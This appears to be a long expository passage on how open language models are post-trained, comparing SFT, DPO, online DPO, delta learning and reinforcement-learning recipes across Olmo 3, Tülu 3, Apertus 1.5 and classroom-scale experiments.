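Olmo 3 keeps the sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Its Think models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, so their SFT examples need reasoning traces, which the Allen Institute generated with other models. Some parts of the mixture are also much larger than in Tülu 3. The 7-billion-parameter version uses 223,123 persona prompts for precise instruction following, up from 29,980. Reinforcement learning now covers code and general chat as well as mathematics and checkable instructions, and uses an algorithm based on GRPO instead of PPO.

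Most benchmarks show the consistent gains that *Olmo 3* reports across all three stages, but IFEval is an exception. The 32-billion-parameter Think model's IFEval score fell from 83.9 after SFT to 80.6 after DPO, then rose to 89.0 after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's score also fell after DPO, from 77.9 to 75.9. Repeated evaluations of one model on IFEval typically differ by about 0.9 points, so both drops are probably real.

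The Allen Institute continued the 32-billion-parameter run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The score on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the score on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1. On AlpacaEval, a measure of chat, DPO had raised the score from 69.1 to 78.6, but the first 750 steps lowered it to 74.2 and the longer run lowered it to 69.1, erasing the gain from preference training. New York University's short run measures only Countdown, so a student there could not see one stage undo another in this way.

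Outsiders can rerun these stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, repeated SFT, DPO and GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with the published data, and its DPO run needed only eight GPUs. But an open recipe can still have gaps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a similar attempt with OLMo 2, for which the logged settings of the original reinforcement-learning runs are not public. Those runs' names include learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, while the published commands use 5 × 10⁻⁷.

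### A worse SFT model can be a better start

In a course, students usually pick the best SFT checkpoint and run DPO from there. In *Research in the Wild*, a set of slides on taking academic methods into large open models, Geng and Lambert (2026) warn that this can go wrong. They describe two SFT models, one of which scored lower than the other before DPO but much higher after it. The slides give no numbers, so it is hard to know how large or how common the effect is.

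*StatLLaMA* (2026) applied DPO to several SFT versions of a model specialized in statistics. One version had balanced abilities, while another was better at statistics but had lost some general ability. After DPO, the second version scored 1.1 to 1.5 points higher than the balanced one on all three benchmarks. These differences are small, but they suggest that DPO restored much of the general ability that SFT had weakened and preserved the gains in statistics. A developer can't tell from an SFT score which losses the next stage will repair.

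*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a smaller experiment, found that the better SFT model did lead to the better final model. On a paraphrase recognition task, DPO reached 90.05% accuracy when it started after nine passes of SFT and 89.77% after three. DPO without SFT reached 89.46%, close to the 89.87% from SFT alone. This seems to contradict the classroom belief that DPO works badly without SFT, but it is weak evidence about open-ended chat. In a task with two possible labels, a preference pair contains almost the same information as a labelled example, so SFT and DPO were training the model to do nearly the same thing.

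The choice of starting model matters for reinforcement learning too. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on GSM8K from an SFT model and from the DPO model built on it. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model drifted further from its starting point to get there, and the stronger starting model usually did better on the test problems. *Olmo 3* likewise reports larger gains from reinforcement learning after DPO than directly after SFT. A team that judged each stage by its own score would miss these effects. Testing for them means taking every promising SFT model through the later stages, which takes a lot of compute at 32 billion parameters.

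### Reinforcement learning before DPO

The Allen Institute (Ai2) has not replaced its Olmo 3 recipe. Olmo-core 3, which it announced in October 2026, is training software rather than a new recipe. The newest detailed recipe comes from the Swiss Apertus project, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre lead. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that accept images and audio as well as text.

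Apertus 1.5 begins with SFT on 3.7 million text examples, along with image and audio data. The team first trained a throwaway model to decide which of the mathematics and instruction-following prompts should come with a reasoning trace, and ran it eight times on each prompt. Prompts it solved at least once went into the mixture with a plain answer, and the rest got a verified trace. The team used this filter because, in earlier tests with thinking switched on, training on traces had raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14, mostly because about a quarter of the traces fell into repetition.

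A second round of SFT follows because the first, which used sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, made the smaller model worse at finding information in long inputs. Its score on inputs of 262,144 tokens fell from 54.8 to 8.3, while its scores on short inputs did not change. Classroom evaluations use short prompts, so they would not detect this drop.

Next comes RLVR on 349,300 prompts, followed by DPO, the reverse of the order in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. At 70 billion parameters, the model's responses averaged 253 tokens after RLVR. DPO brought them back up to 495 and raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4, while IFEval stayed within a point. Olmo 3.1 Think gives a reason to put DPO last, since its long final reinforcement-learning run wiped out the gains in chat. But Xu and colleagues don't report a run with the two stages swapped, and the Olmo result compares reinforcement learning with and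 without DPO before it, so neither shows which order is better.

The 8-billion-parameter Apertus then goes through one more short stage. A judge model reads each response together with a published charter of values and writes feedback. Apertus learns to give the response the probabilities it would have had if the prompt had included the feedback. In early tests this stage made the larger model worse at mathematics, so the team released that model without it. They later traced the problem to tokenizer settings that differed between this stage and the one before. Students who run each stage as a separate exercise can't make this kind of mistake or learn to check for it.

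Other recipes have grown even longer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents eight consecutive stages, starting from the public base model GLM-4.5-Air. A student who expects production to consist of SFT, DPO and one round of reinforcement learning has a picture closer to the open recipes of 2024 than to those of 2026.

### Repeated rounds and fresh responses

Going through the stages once is also a simplification. According to Lambert and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3.1 over multiple rounds, using outputs from the previous round's model and large amounts of human feedback. The idea is that preference pairs made from an old model's responses become less relevant as the model improves.

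One way to run such rounds is rejection sampling. The current model writes several responses to every SFT prompt, and a reward model or judge model ranks them together with the original response. The best one becomes the new SFT example, the others supply rejected responses for preference pairs, and the whole pipeline repeats until scores stop improving. Expert iteration in Stanford's CS336 is a similar but simpler method, in which a program checks the answers instead of a model ranking them.

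Lambert and colleagues tried rejection sampling for Tülu 3 but dropped it because the gains were too small for the computing power it needed. Publicly available judges were poor at identifying the best response. Results were much better when the original response stayed among the candidates, which suggests that the judge's top choice among the new responses was often worse than the original. Students in CS336 don't have this problem because good writing can't make the program accept a wrong answer.

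Online DPO makes new pairs throughout training. At each step the current model writes responses, a reward model or judge picks a better and a worse one, and the DPO loss updates the model. Lambert and colleagues tried this too, with two responses per prompt and a reward model they had trained on public preference data and their own mathematics pairs. Starting from a model that had already been through DPO, they trained on 200,000 responses to mathematics problems. GSM8K scores improved little or not at all, MATH scores fell, and they didn't pursue the method much further.

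Two years later, online DPO is central to Apertus 1.5. Xu and colleagues compared several training methods on the 8-billion-parameter model, all starting from the same SFT checkpoint, which scored 80.2 on IFEval. DPO on a fixed set of pairs left the score at 80.0, while online DPO raised it to 86.1. RLVR, which uses programs to check the constraints, reached 85.8, and RLVR followed by online DPO reached 89.6. Online DPO therefore did as well as RLVR on a benchmark designed to be checked by programs, although its judge model rated only how helpful each response was.

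The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why one failed and the other worked. Apertus used general prompts instead of mathematics problems, and a prompted 27-billion-parameter judge model instead of a trained reward model. It also sampled several responses per prompt (eight in this test, 12 in the released version) and paired the best with the worst. These pairs carry more signal than random ones, because two random responses from one model are often about equally good, while the best and worst of 12 usually differ clearly.

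Generating fresh responses for online DPO takes a lot of computing. The final 8-billion-parameter run covered 242,688 prompts and about 2.9 million responses, and used 24 computing nodes for just under 12 hours, with a third of them running the judge. The method also failed to transfer directly to the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. Online DPO straight after RLVR gave short, brittle responses, so Xu and colleagues had to run ordinary DPO on fixed pairs first.

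## What is lost when a student downloads a ready-made preference set?

For online DPO, the Apertus team generated its own responses and ran a judge model on them. A student who downloads UltraFeedback skips this work because someone else has already chosen the prompts, the models that answered them, the judge and the rule for turning scores into pairs. The student can vary only the steps that follow. Using a ready-made set saves time in a ten-week course, but also makes it easy to believe that the pairs matter less than the loss function.

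One set of experiments suggests that the source of the responses matters more than the choice of preference-training algorithm. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on pairs of responses from small Qwen 2.5 models. Replacing DPO with SimPO lowered the average over 11 benchmarks by 1.0 point, from 63.4 to 62.4. Keeping DPO but taking the responses from even smaller Qwen models lowered it by 4.1 points, to 59.3.

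### From a prompt to a preference pair

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) started with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 down to Pythia-12B, and collected one response from each. They also gave the models varying principles to follow, such as honesty, so that the responses would differ more. GPT-4 then read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. Averaging the four scores ranks the responses. A preference pair uses the top response as chosen and one of the other three as rejected.

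Suppose the prompt is "In two sentences, explain why leaves turn red in autumn", and the judge gives these (invented) scores.

| Response | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and detailed, but six sentences long | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| B: two sentences with a small error | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| C: two vague sentences | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.75 |
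| D: an answer about why trees lose their leaves | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |

Response A is chosen even though it ignores the user's two-sentence limit. If D is rejected, the pair mainly rewards staying on topic. If B is rejected, the pair rewards writing six accurate sentences when the user asked for two. The average scores differ by 2.25 in the first pair and 0.25 in the second, but the DPO loss doesn't include scores, so it treats both pairs alike. A student who downloads only the chosen and rejected texts has to read them to tell which kind of pair they form.

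Averaging the aspect scores still seems better than asking for a single overall score. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averages and another on GPT-4's overall scores, mixing the same other datasets into both. Across four test sets, the model trained on averages predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the other. Part of this small advantage may come from GPT-4 seeing the four responses side by side when it scored the separate aspects but one at a time when it gave overall scores.

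GPT-4's preference labels agree with a person's about as well as another person's would, but many of them would change if someone else did the labelling. Cui and colleagues asked three university students to compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another about 56% of the time. Random answers would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 did worse on mathematics, coding and logic, where it declared fewer ties and more losses for the model under test than the students did. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were closer to the students' verdicts.

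### Changing one ingredient at a time

Tülu 3 uses the same procedure with newer components. Its pool contains 22 models, according to Geng and Lambert, and GPT-4o replaces GPT-4 as the judge. Lambert and colleagues varied the components separately before they settled on the final data. A student with a downloaded dataset can rarely do this.

One study found that adding new prompts improved the model, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. Four responses to a prompt can form six pairs, so 64,000 prompts can yield about 384,000 pairs. Training on 383,000 pairs from repeated prompts worked about as well as training on 64,000. A student who made extra pairs from UltraFeedback would probably see no benefit and might conclude that 64,000 pairs are enough, even though new prompts could still improve the model.

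Including on-policy data also helped. This makes sense because a model's own rejected responses contain mistakes it actually makes, whereas those from Pythia-12B may contain mistakes the model would never make. Downloaded pairs have no responses from the student's own model.

The choice of judge made much less difference. Lambert and colleagues tried five judge models, and the averages ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. Some of that spread may be noise from random seeds. Students therefore lose little by accepting someone else's choice of judge, at least among strong judges. They also save money. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, a hundred times a CS224R student's cloud credit.

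The tuned Tülu 3 mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and by 3.3 at 70 billion. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but old responses may well be less useful to a stronger model. If so, UltraFeedback might work almost as well as any newer set for a student training a half-billion-parameter model.

### Two weak models can improve a stronger one

The Tülu 3 procedure rests on the assumption that the chosen responses should be as good as possible. Geng and colleagues tested this by using responses from models no better than the one they were training. In one experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, after SFT, on responses from two small Llama 3.2 models. The 3-billion-parameter model scores 75.7 on GSM8K, and the 1-billion-parameter model scores 44.4.

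| Further training | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| SFT on the 3-billion model's responses | 70.3 |
| SFT on the 1-billion model's responses | 46.4 |
| DPO, preferring the 3-billion model's responses to the 1-billion model's | 81.5 |

Training Tülu 3 to imitate either small model made it worse, but training it to prefer one model's responses to the other's made it better than both. This method, used for Olmo 3's preference pairs, is called delta learning because it relies on the difference in quality between the two responses.

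The loss functions suggest why this can happen. SFT trains the model to reproduce the small model's errors along with its good habits, whereas in DPO, whatever the two responses have in common largely cancels out. For instance, both small Llamas may share a clumsy style, but the larger one may check its arithmetic more often. Training on a pair of their responses then rewards checking arithmetic and has little effect on style. The model being trained can apply that preference to its own, better responses.

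Geng and colleagues isolated the effect using an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average when asked to include some. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model began to turn almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the number to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1. The direction of the gap mattered, but the pairs contained no signal for when to stop adding headings.

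They also proved that delta learning can work for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier. Here each model is a direction θ in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the correct direction θ\*. Let α be the cosine of that angle. Training a student classifier to prefer the labels of a better teacher, θ_c, to those of a worse one, θ_r, moves it on average along

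$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The component of *v* in the correct direction is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, even if both are weak. The rest of *v* comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, those errors are usually almost perpendicular to the student's own, so a short step along *v* helps the student more than it hurts.

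Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is right 80% of the time and two teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student. The models' cosines with the correct direction are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the useful component of the difference between the teachers is 0.28. However, the improvement is tiny. If all three models' errors are perpendicular to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, and training indefinitely would lower it to 57%, below both teachers.

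The theorem therefore shows how a gap can move the student in the right direction and why training has to stop in time, but it can't explain a gain of more than five points on GSM8K. It also doesn't explain why imitation fails, because in the same example a little imitation of the 70% teacher would help the student too, for the same reason that averaging two independent guesses helps.

Delta learning also worked as a full replacement for the Tülu 3 preference data. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion version, and used no judge. The average score was 63.4, compared with 63.0 with the original data. They chose the best of several random seeds and dataset sizes, so this is best read as a tie. Generating the responses took only about 6% as much computing. The chosen responses were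 worse than Tülu 3's, and GPT-4o rated them 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44.

Model size was a decent substitute for GPT-4o as the judge. When GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9.

### What makes a gap useful?

Geng and colleagues made 21 preference datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred. Scores after DPO rose with the average quality gap between preferred and rejected responses, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale rated by GPT-4o.

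Two of the 21 datasets left the model worse than before DPO. Their chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and their rejected responses from the 32-billion and 14-billion models. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that even the rejected responses were much better than what the 8-billion-parameter model could write, and that lowering their probability therefore discouraged good behaviour.

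*Rethinking DPO* (2025) suggests that the rejected side can dominate because of the logarithms in the loss. Lowering a probability from 0.2 to 0.1 changes its logarithm as much as raising it from 0.2 to 0.4, so pushing a response down takes a smaller change in probability than pulling one up. If both responses become less likely, the model must be giving more probability to responses that are not in the dataset.

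Researchers also disagree about how good the chosen response needs to be. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that its quality limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected response worse helps little once the gap between the two is large enough. Geng and colleagues' results support such a limit only when the chosen responses are relatively weak. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which is much weaker than Tülu 3, raised the average by 2.1 points, compared with 6.2 for those from the 3-billion-parameter version. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, better ones added little. The trained model also scored almost six points higher on GSM8K than the model that wrote the chosen responses, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit.

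In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that preference training can improve a model's mathematics even when the pairs favour wrong answers over right ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model on each of four sets of pairs, built from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's responses to the same 3,500 problems. The sets preferred right answers to wrong, right to right, wrong to wrong, and wrong to right. The model scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after, with the highest score coming from the set that preferred right answers to wrong.

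Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. That may be true, but pairs that reward wrong answers arguably should not help at all, so some of the gain could come from DPO training whatever the labels. In a control run by Geng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 63.9 to 64.3 when it was trained to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller Llama, and fell to 63.2 when they reversed the pairs. The labels mattered there, although the differences are small.

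The reasoning in a solution seems to be a useful guide for choosing pairs. Lee and colleagues asked a judge model to rate each solution on five criteria, such as whether it used the numbers in the problem correctly. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rating gaps worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the one before.

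Preference pairs built from two models' responses can also teach unwanted differences between the models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen is better than the 1.5-billion one on most benchmarks but easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). After delta learning on their responses, Tülu 3's score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original preference data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause.

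It is also unclear when imitation will fail. SFT on responses from stronger models improved Tülu 3, and the stronger those models were, the more it helped. The Allen Institute found otherwise with a 7-billion-parameter development version of Olmo 3 Think. The model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks, while Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, averaged 83.2. SFT on those responses lowered the model's score to 64.5, whereas DPO that paired them with rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised it to 72.9. The Allen Institute attributes this to the model having already trained on better examples during SFT. If so, the quality of a response has to be judged against a model's past data as well as its current ability.

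### How Olmo 3 Instruct combines its pairs

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, the Allen Institute first tried to modernize the UltraFeedback procedure by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and updating the pool of models. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter development model, the resulting data brought no improvement over the older OLMo 2 preference data.

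| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 |
| New judge and new models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

The problem was probably that nearly all the new models were good, which made the chosen and rejected responses too similar. Adding weak models and always rejecting the worst response fixed this. The improvement is evidence against the view that the rejected response hardly matters. However, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also considers some contrast between the responses necessary, and a set of good models may not have provided enough.

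In each delta pair, the response from Qwen3 32B is labeled as preferred over the one from Qwen3 0.6B, so no judge is needed. Combining these with the judged pairs raised the average score by 2.8 points over delta pairs alone, but most of that gain came from BigBench Hard, a test of general reasoning, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was about one point. The two kinds of pairs probably complement each other, but less than the overall average suggests.

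Because people rarely stop after one question, the Allen Institute also added 10,000 multi-turn conversations, which have no counterpart in UltraFeedback. In half of them, a model extended an original prompt with follow-up requests. In the other half, the earlier turns were related questions or paraphrases of the prompt. The chosen and rejected versions differ only in the final response, so the label can't refer to anything earlier. A stronger and a weaker model each wrote one of the two final responses, using either GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or the two Qwen3 models.

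Choosing the prompts was hard. Adding more coding prompts made the model worse at coding, perhaps because the two responses to those prompts did not differ usefully. The Allen Institute eventually compared nine hand-made mixtures with a nearly uniform sample and kept the best. Geng and Lambert list prompt mixing among the details that research had not studied. They also report that Hugging Face settled on a similar arrangement of preference data for SmolLM3, a small open model.

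The amount of data needed tuning as well. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until the model had trained on about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data either did not help or lowered them. Scores on the 2024 AIME competition problems were still rising at that point. No single amount was best on every benchmark, so the Allen Institute tried different dataset sizes together with different learning rates and picked a compromise. Geng and colleagues likewise found that training on a subset of their 264,806 pairs usually worked slightly better than training on all of them.

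In a single pass over the data, more pairs also mean more updates. Early updates may teach the model the useful difference between good and bad responses, while later ones may exaggerate whatever else separates them, as happened with the bold headings. A student who trains on 10,000 pairs may never reach the point where more data makes the model worse. But for a half-billion-parameter model with a different learning rate, performance may not peak at 75,000 pairs as it did for Olmo 3, so a student can't copy that number.

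### The same pairs mean different things to different models

UltraFeedback's source models date from 2023 or earlier, while CS224R students train Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba released in September 2024. Small models had improved a great deal in the meantime. When Geng and colleagues checked the Chatbot Arena ratings in March 2025, only three of UltraFeedback's 17 models rated higher than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B.

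Geng and colleagues removed those three models' responses from UltraFeedback and used the rest to train two Llama models. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 57.8 to 54.0 and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same data instead raised the averages to 59.0 and 64.5. Old preference pairs can therefore still improve a newer model, even when training it to imitate the chosen responses makes it worse.

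A student may well get a different result, because Qwen2.5-0.5B is newer than the source models but far smaller than most of them. Even Alibaba's instruct version averages 34.3 on Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Many of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback are probably still better than anything the student's model can write, so SFT on them could help. The student would then have no reason to suspect that the same training would damage a model of 3 or 8 billion parameters.

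A student can still learn some lessons about data from a fixed file. UltraFeedback includes scores, so a student can compare pairs with wide and narrow score gaps, test whether reversing the labels does harm, or measure how performance changes with the number of prompts. These comparisons can show that DPO learns from differences between responses and that some pairs are more useful than others.

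A student can't learn from a fixed file how the value of a pair depends on the model being trained. That requires varying which models write the responses, including the student's own, or training models of different strengths on the same pairs. The file also hides the choice of prompts. UltraFeedback has no deliberately added safety conversations, for example, so a student who finds that DPO barely changes refusals may be seeing an effect of the prompts rather than of DPO.

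Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data still includes 22,303 prompts from UltraFeedback, out of 259,922 in total. The Allen Institute kept these prompts but generated new responses.

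## Do method rankings found on small models hold on large ones?

Students who download their preference pairs spend most of a project on methods. In the CS224R reports that give win rates, DPO beats SFT. Lambert and colleagues made a similar comparison while developing Tülu 3, also training on UltraFeedback but starting from an early SFT version of their 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary DPO lowered the model's average score on their benchmarks from 55.7 to 55.2.

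### Settings mattered more than methods

| Method | Learning rate | β | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0325 | 1 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
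| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

The best runs of the four methods range from 52.9 to 57.3, while runs of length-normalized DPO alone range from 46.8 to 57.3. Training length-normalized DPO for one pass instead of three, with the same learning rate and β, raised the average by 3.9 points.

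These runs can't show which method is best, because length-normalized DPO was tried six times and ordinary DPO only once. That one run used three passes over the data, and a single pass might have helped ordinary DPO as much as it helped the length-normalized version.

The students' result and the Tülu 3 result are also compatible because they use different measures. A win rate compares chat responses, while the Tülu 3 average also covers knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. DPO can improve chat a lot but the other skills only a little. In the finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, DPO nearly tripled the AlpacaEval score but raised the average by only 4.1 points. A student's win rate is therefore weak evidence that DPO improves a model's general capability.

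A poorly chosen setting can also make better data look worse. Lambert and colleagues tried several learning rates on two preference mixtures at 70 billion parameters. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, an earlier mixture beat the one they finally used by 72.7 to 71.1, but at 2 × 10⁻⁷ it lost by 71.2 to 74.4. If they had tested only the higher rate, they might have chosen the earlier mixture.

### A copied β means something else

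The values of β in the table are not comparable across methods, because length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. This division is meant to counteract human and model judges' preference for long responses. In a 300-token response, Tülu 3's β of 5 gives each token a weight of 5/300, or about 0.017, while ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1 gives each token a weight of 0.1.

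β also determines how far the model has to move before the loss eases off. Take two responses of 300 tokens and a margin of 1, where the probability in the DPO loss is 0.73. Ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1 reaches this margin when the two log-ratios differ by 10. Length-normalized DPO with a β of 5 needs an average difference of 0.2 per token, or 60 in total, so it lets the model move six times as far.

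If a student used β = 5 in ordinary DPO, a total difference of 0.2 would be enough, and the model would change much less. Using β = 0.1 in the length-normalized version would require a difference of 10 for every token. No usable model reaches that, so the loss would keep changing the model until training stopped. In the table's three-pass runs, the average fell from 55.7 to 46.8 as β decreased from 15 to 2, which fits this explanation.

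The effect of a loss function can also depend on the settings around it. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) reran the published DPO recipe for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which uses length-normalized DPO, a β of 5 and batches of 128 pairs. Shiromani compared it with a plain recipe, run from the same SFT model, that used ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, a β of 0.1 and batches of 8. The comparison measured how much more each update changed the model's predictions than a random weight change of the same size. At equal distances from the SFT model, the figure was about 1,500 for the published recipe and 240 to 310 for the plain one.

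Switching the plain recipe to the published loss made no difference to Shiromani's measure of how much predictions change. But removing that loss from the published recipe cut the measure by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3, because the loss had an effect only with large batches. A student who starts from a plain recipe and changes one thing at a time would conclude that the loss doesn't matter. The measure doesn't capture quality, since a larger change in predictions can be a change for the worse. But both recipes trained the same model, of a size that students use, so model size can't explain the difference between them.

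### PPO against DPO

Later in development, Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO more carefully. They trained a reward model on one of their DPO mixtures and ran PPO on the same prompts at four KL penalty strengths. PPO's best averages were slightly lower than DPO's.

In Tülu 3, PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes, and DPO about 4 hours on one. With eight GPUs per node, that is about 448 GPU-hours against 32. The team trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought more tuning might well improve PPO. They used DPO for the preference stage mainly because it needed less compute. That choice is therefore not evidence that DPO gives better results than reinforcement learning, and a company with more computing power could reasonably choose differently.

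### The same methods at several sizes

Few studies run the same methods at several model sizes. Li's study covers the classroom range best. In it, SimPO went from last place at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, but that rise depends on how strictly the grader enforces answer format. The table gives GSM8K accuracy under strict and lenient grading. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad.

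| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, lenient | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under lenient grading at 7 billion parameters, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth. The model trained with SimPO had learned to format its answers well, but it didn't solve the most problems.

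SimPO's poor results at 1.5 billion may also come from its settings. The SimPO loss levels off once the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by γ/β, where γ is a target margin. Lambert and colleagues used ratios of 0.5 and 0.3. Li set γ to 0.5 and β to 0.1, a ratio of 5, which is practically out of reach because the chosen response's tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable on average as the rejected one's.

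The reversal between SFT and DPO is more convincing because it appears under both kinds of grading. With lenient grading, SFT leads by 5.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and trails by 4.7 at 7 billion. On 1,319 test problems, each gap is about three standard errors. When Li reran the five methods at 1.5 billion with three seeds each, their order under strict grading stayed the same. At 7 billion, a bug made the repeat runs identical, so there is in effect one run per method.

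Even this reversal may have as much to do with data as with algorithms. SFT used the solutions that come with GSM8K, while the preference pairs came from the model's own responses. A model that solves 31% of the problems can learn a lot from those solutions, but one that already solves 76% may write better ones itself and so gain little from imitating them. Delta learning relies on the same difference between imitating a response and preferring it to a worse one.

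Reinforcement learning's rank changed even between two models small enough for a classroom. A version of GRPO scored 32.5% at half a billion parameters, slightly below DPO's 34.0%. At 1.5 billion parameters it scored 58.0%, ahead of both SFT and DPO. Li did not run it on the larger models.

The choice of method also mattered far less outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 on MATH. A student who tests only on the kind of problem used in training would overestimate how much the methods differ.

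Li also compared 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each, and none was significantly better than the original. One variant, ORPO, led by 4.1 points on average, but this lead was not significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. An experiment of this size could miss real differences of several points, so the result doesn't show that the variants are equivalent.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reports results for eight methods, each tuned separately on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. At the smaller size, the best runs of all eight scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2, between 10.3 and 11.4. At 8 billion, two families of methods clearly differed. The four that compare the two responses in a pair scored between 26.8 and 28.3, and the four that treat each response separately scored between 20.8 and 23.2. SimPO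 stayed close to DPO at both sizes, which makes it more likely that its collapse in Li's small runs came from the settings.

Rankings can also hold across model sizes. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), GRPO beat DPO and SFT on causal reasoning at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. But classroom models are much smaller, and one with half a billion parameters may produce too few correct answers for GRPO to learn from.

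### Early leaders can finish behind

Rankings can change during a single run as well. Khatri and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

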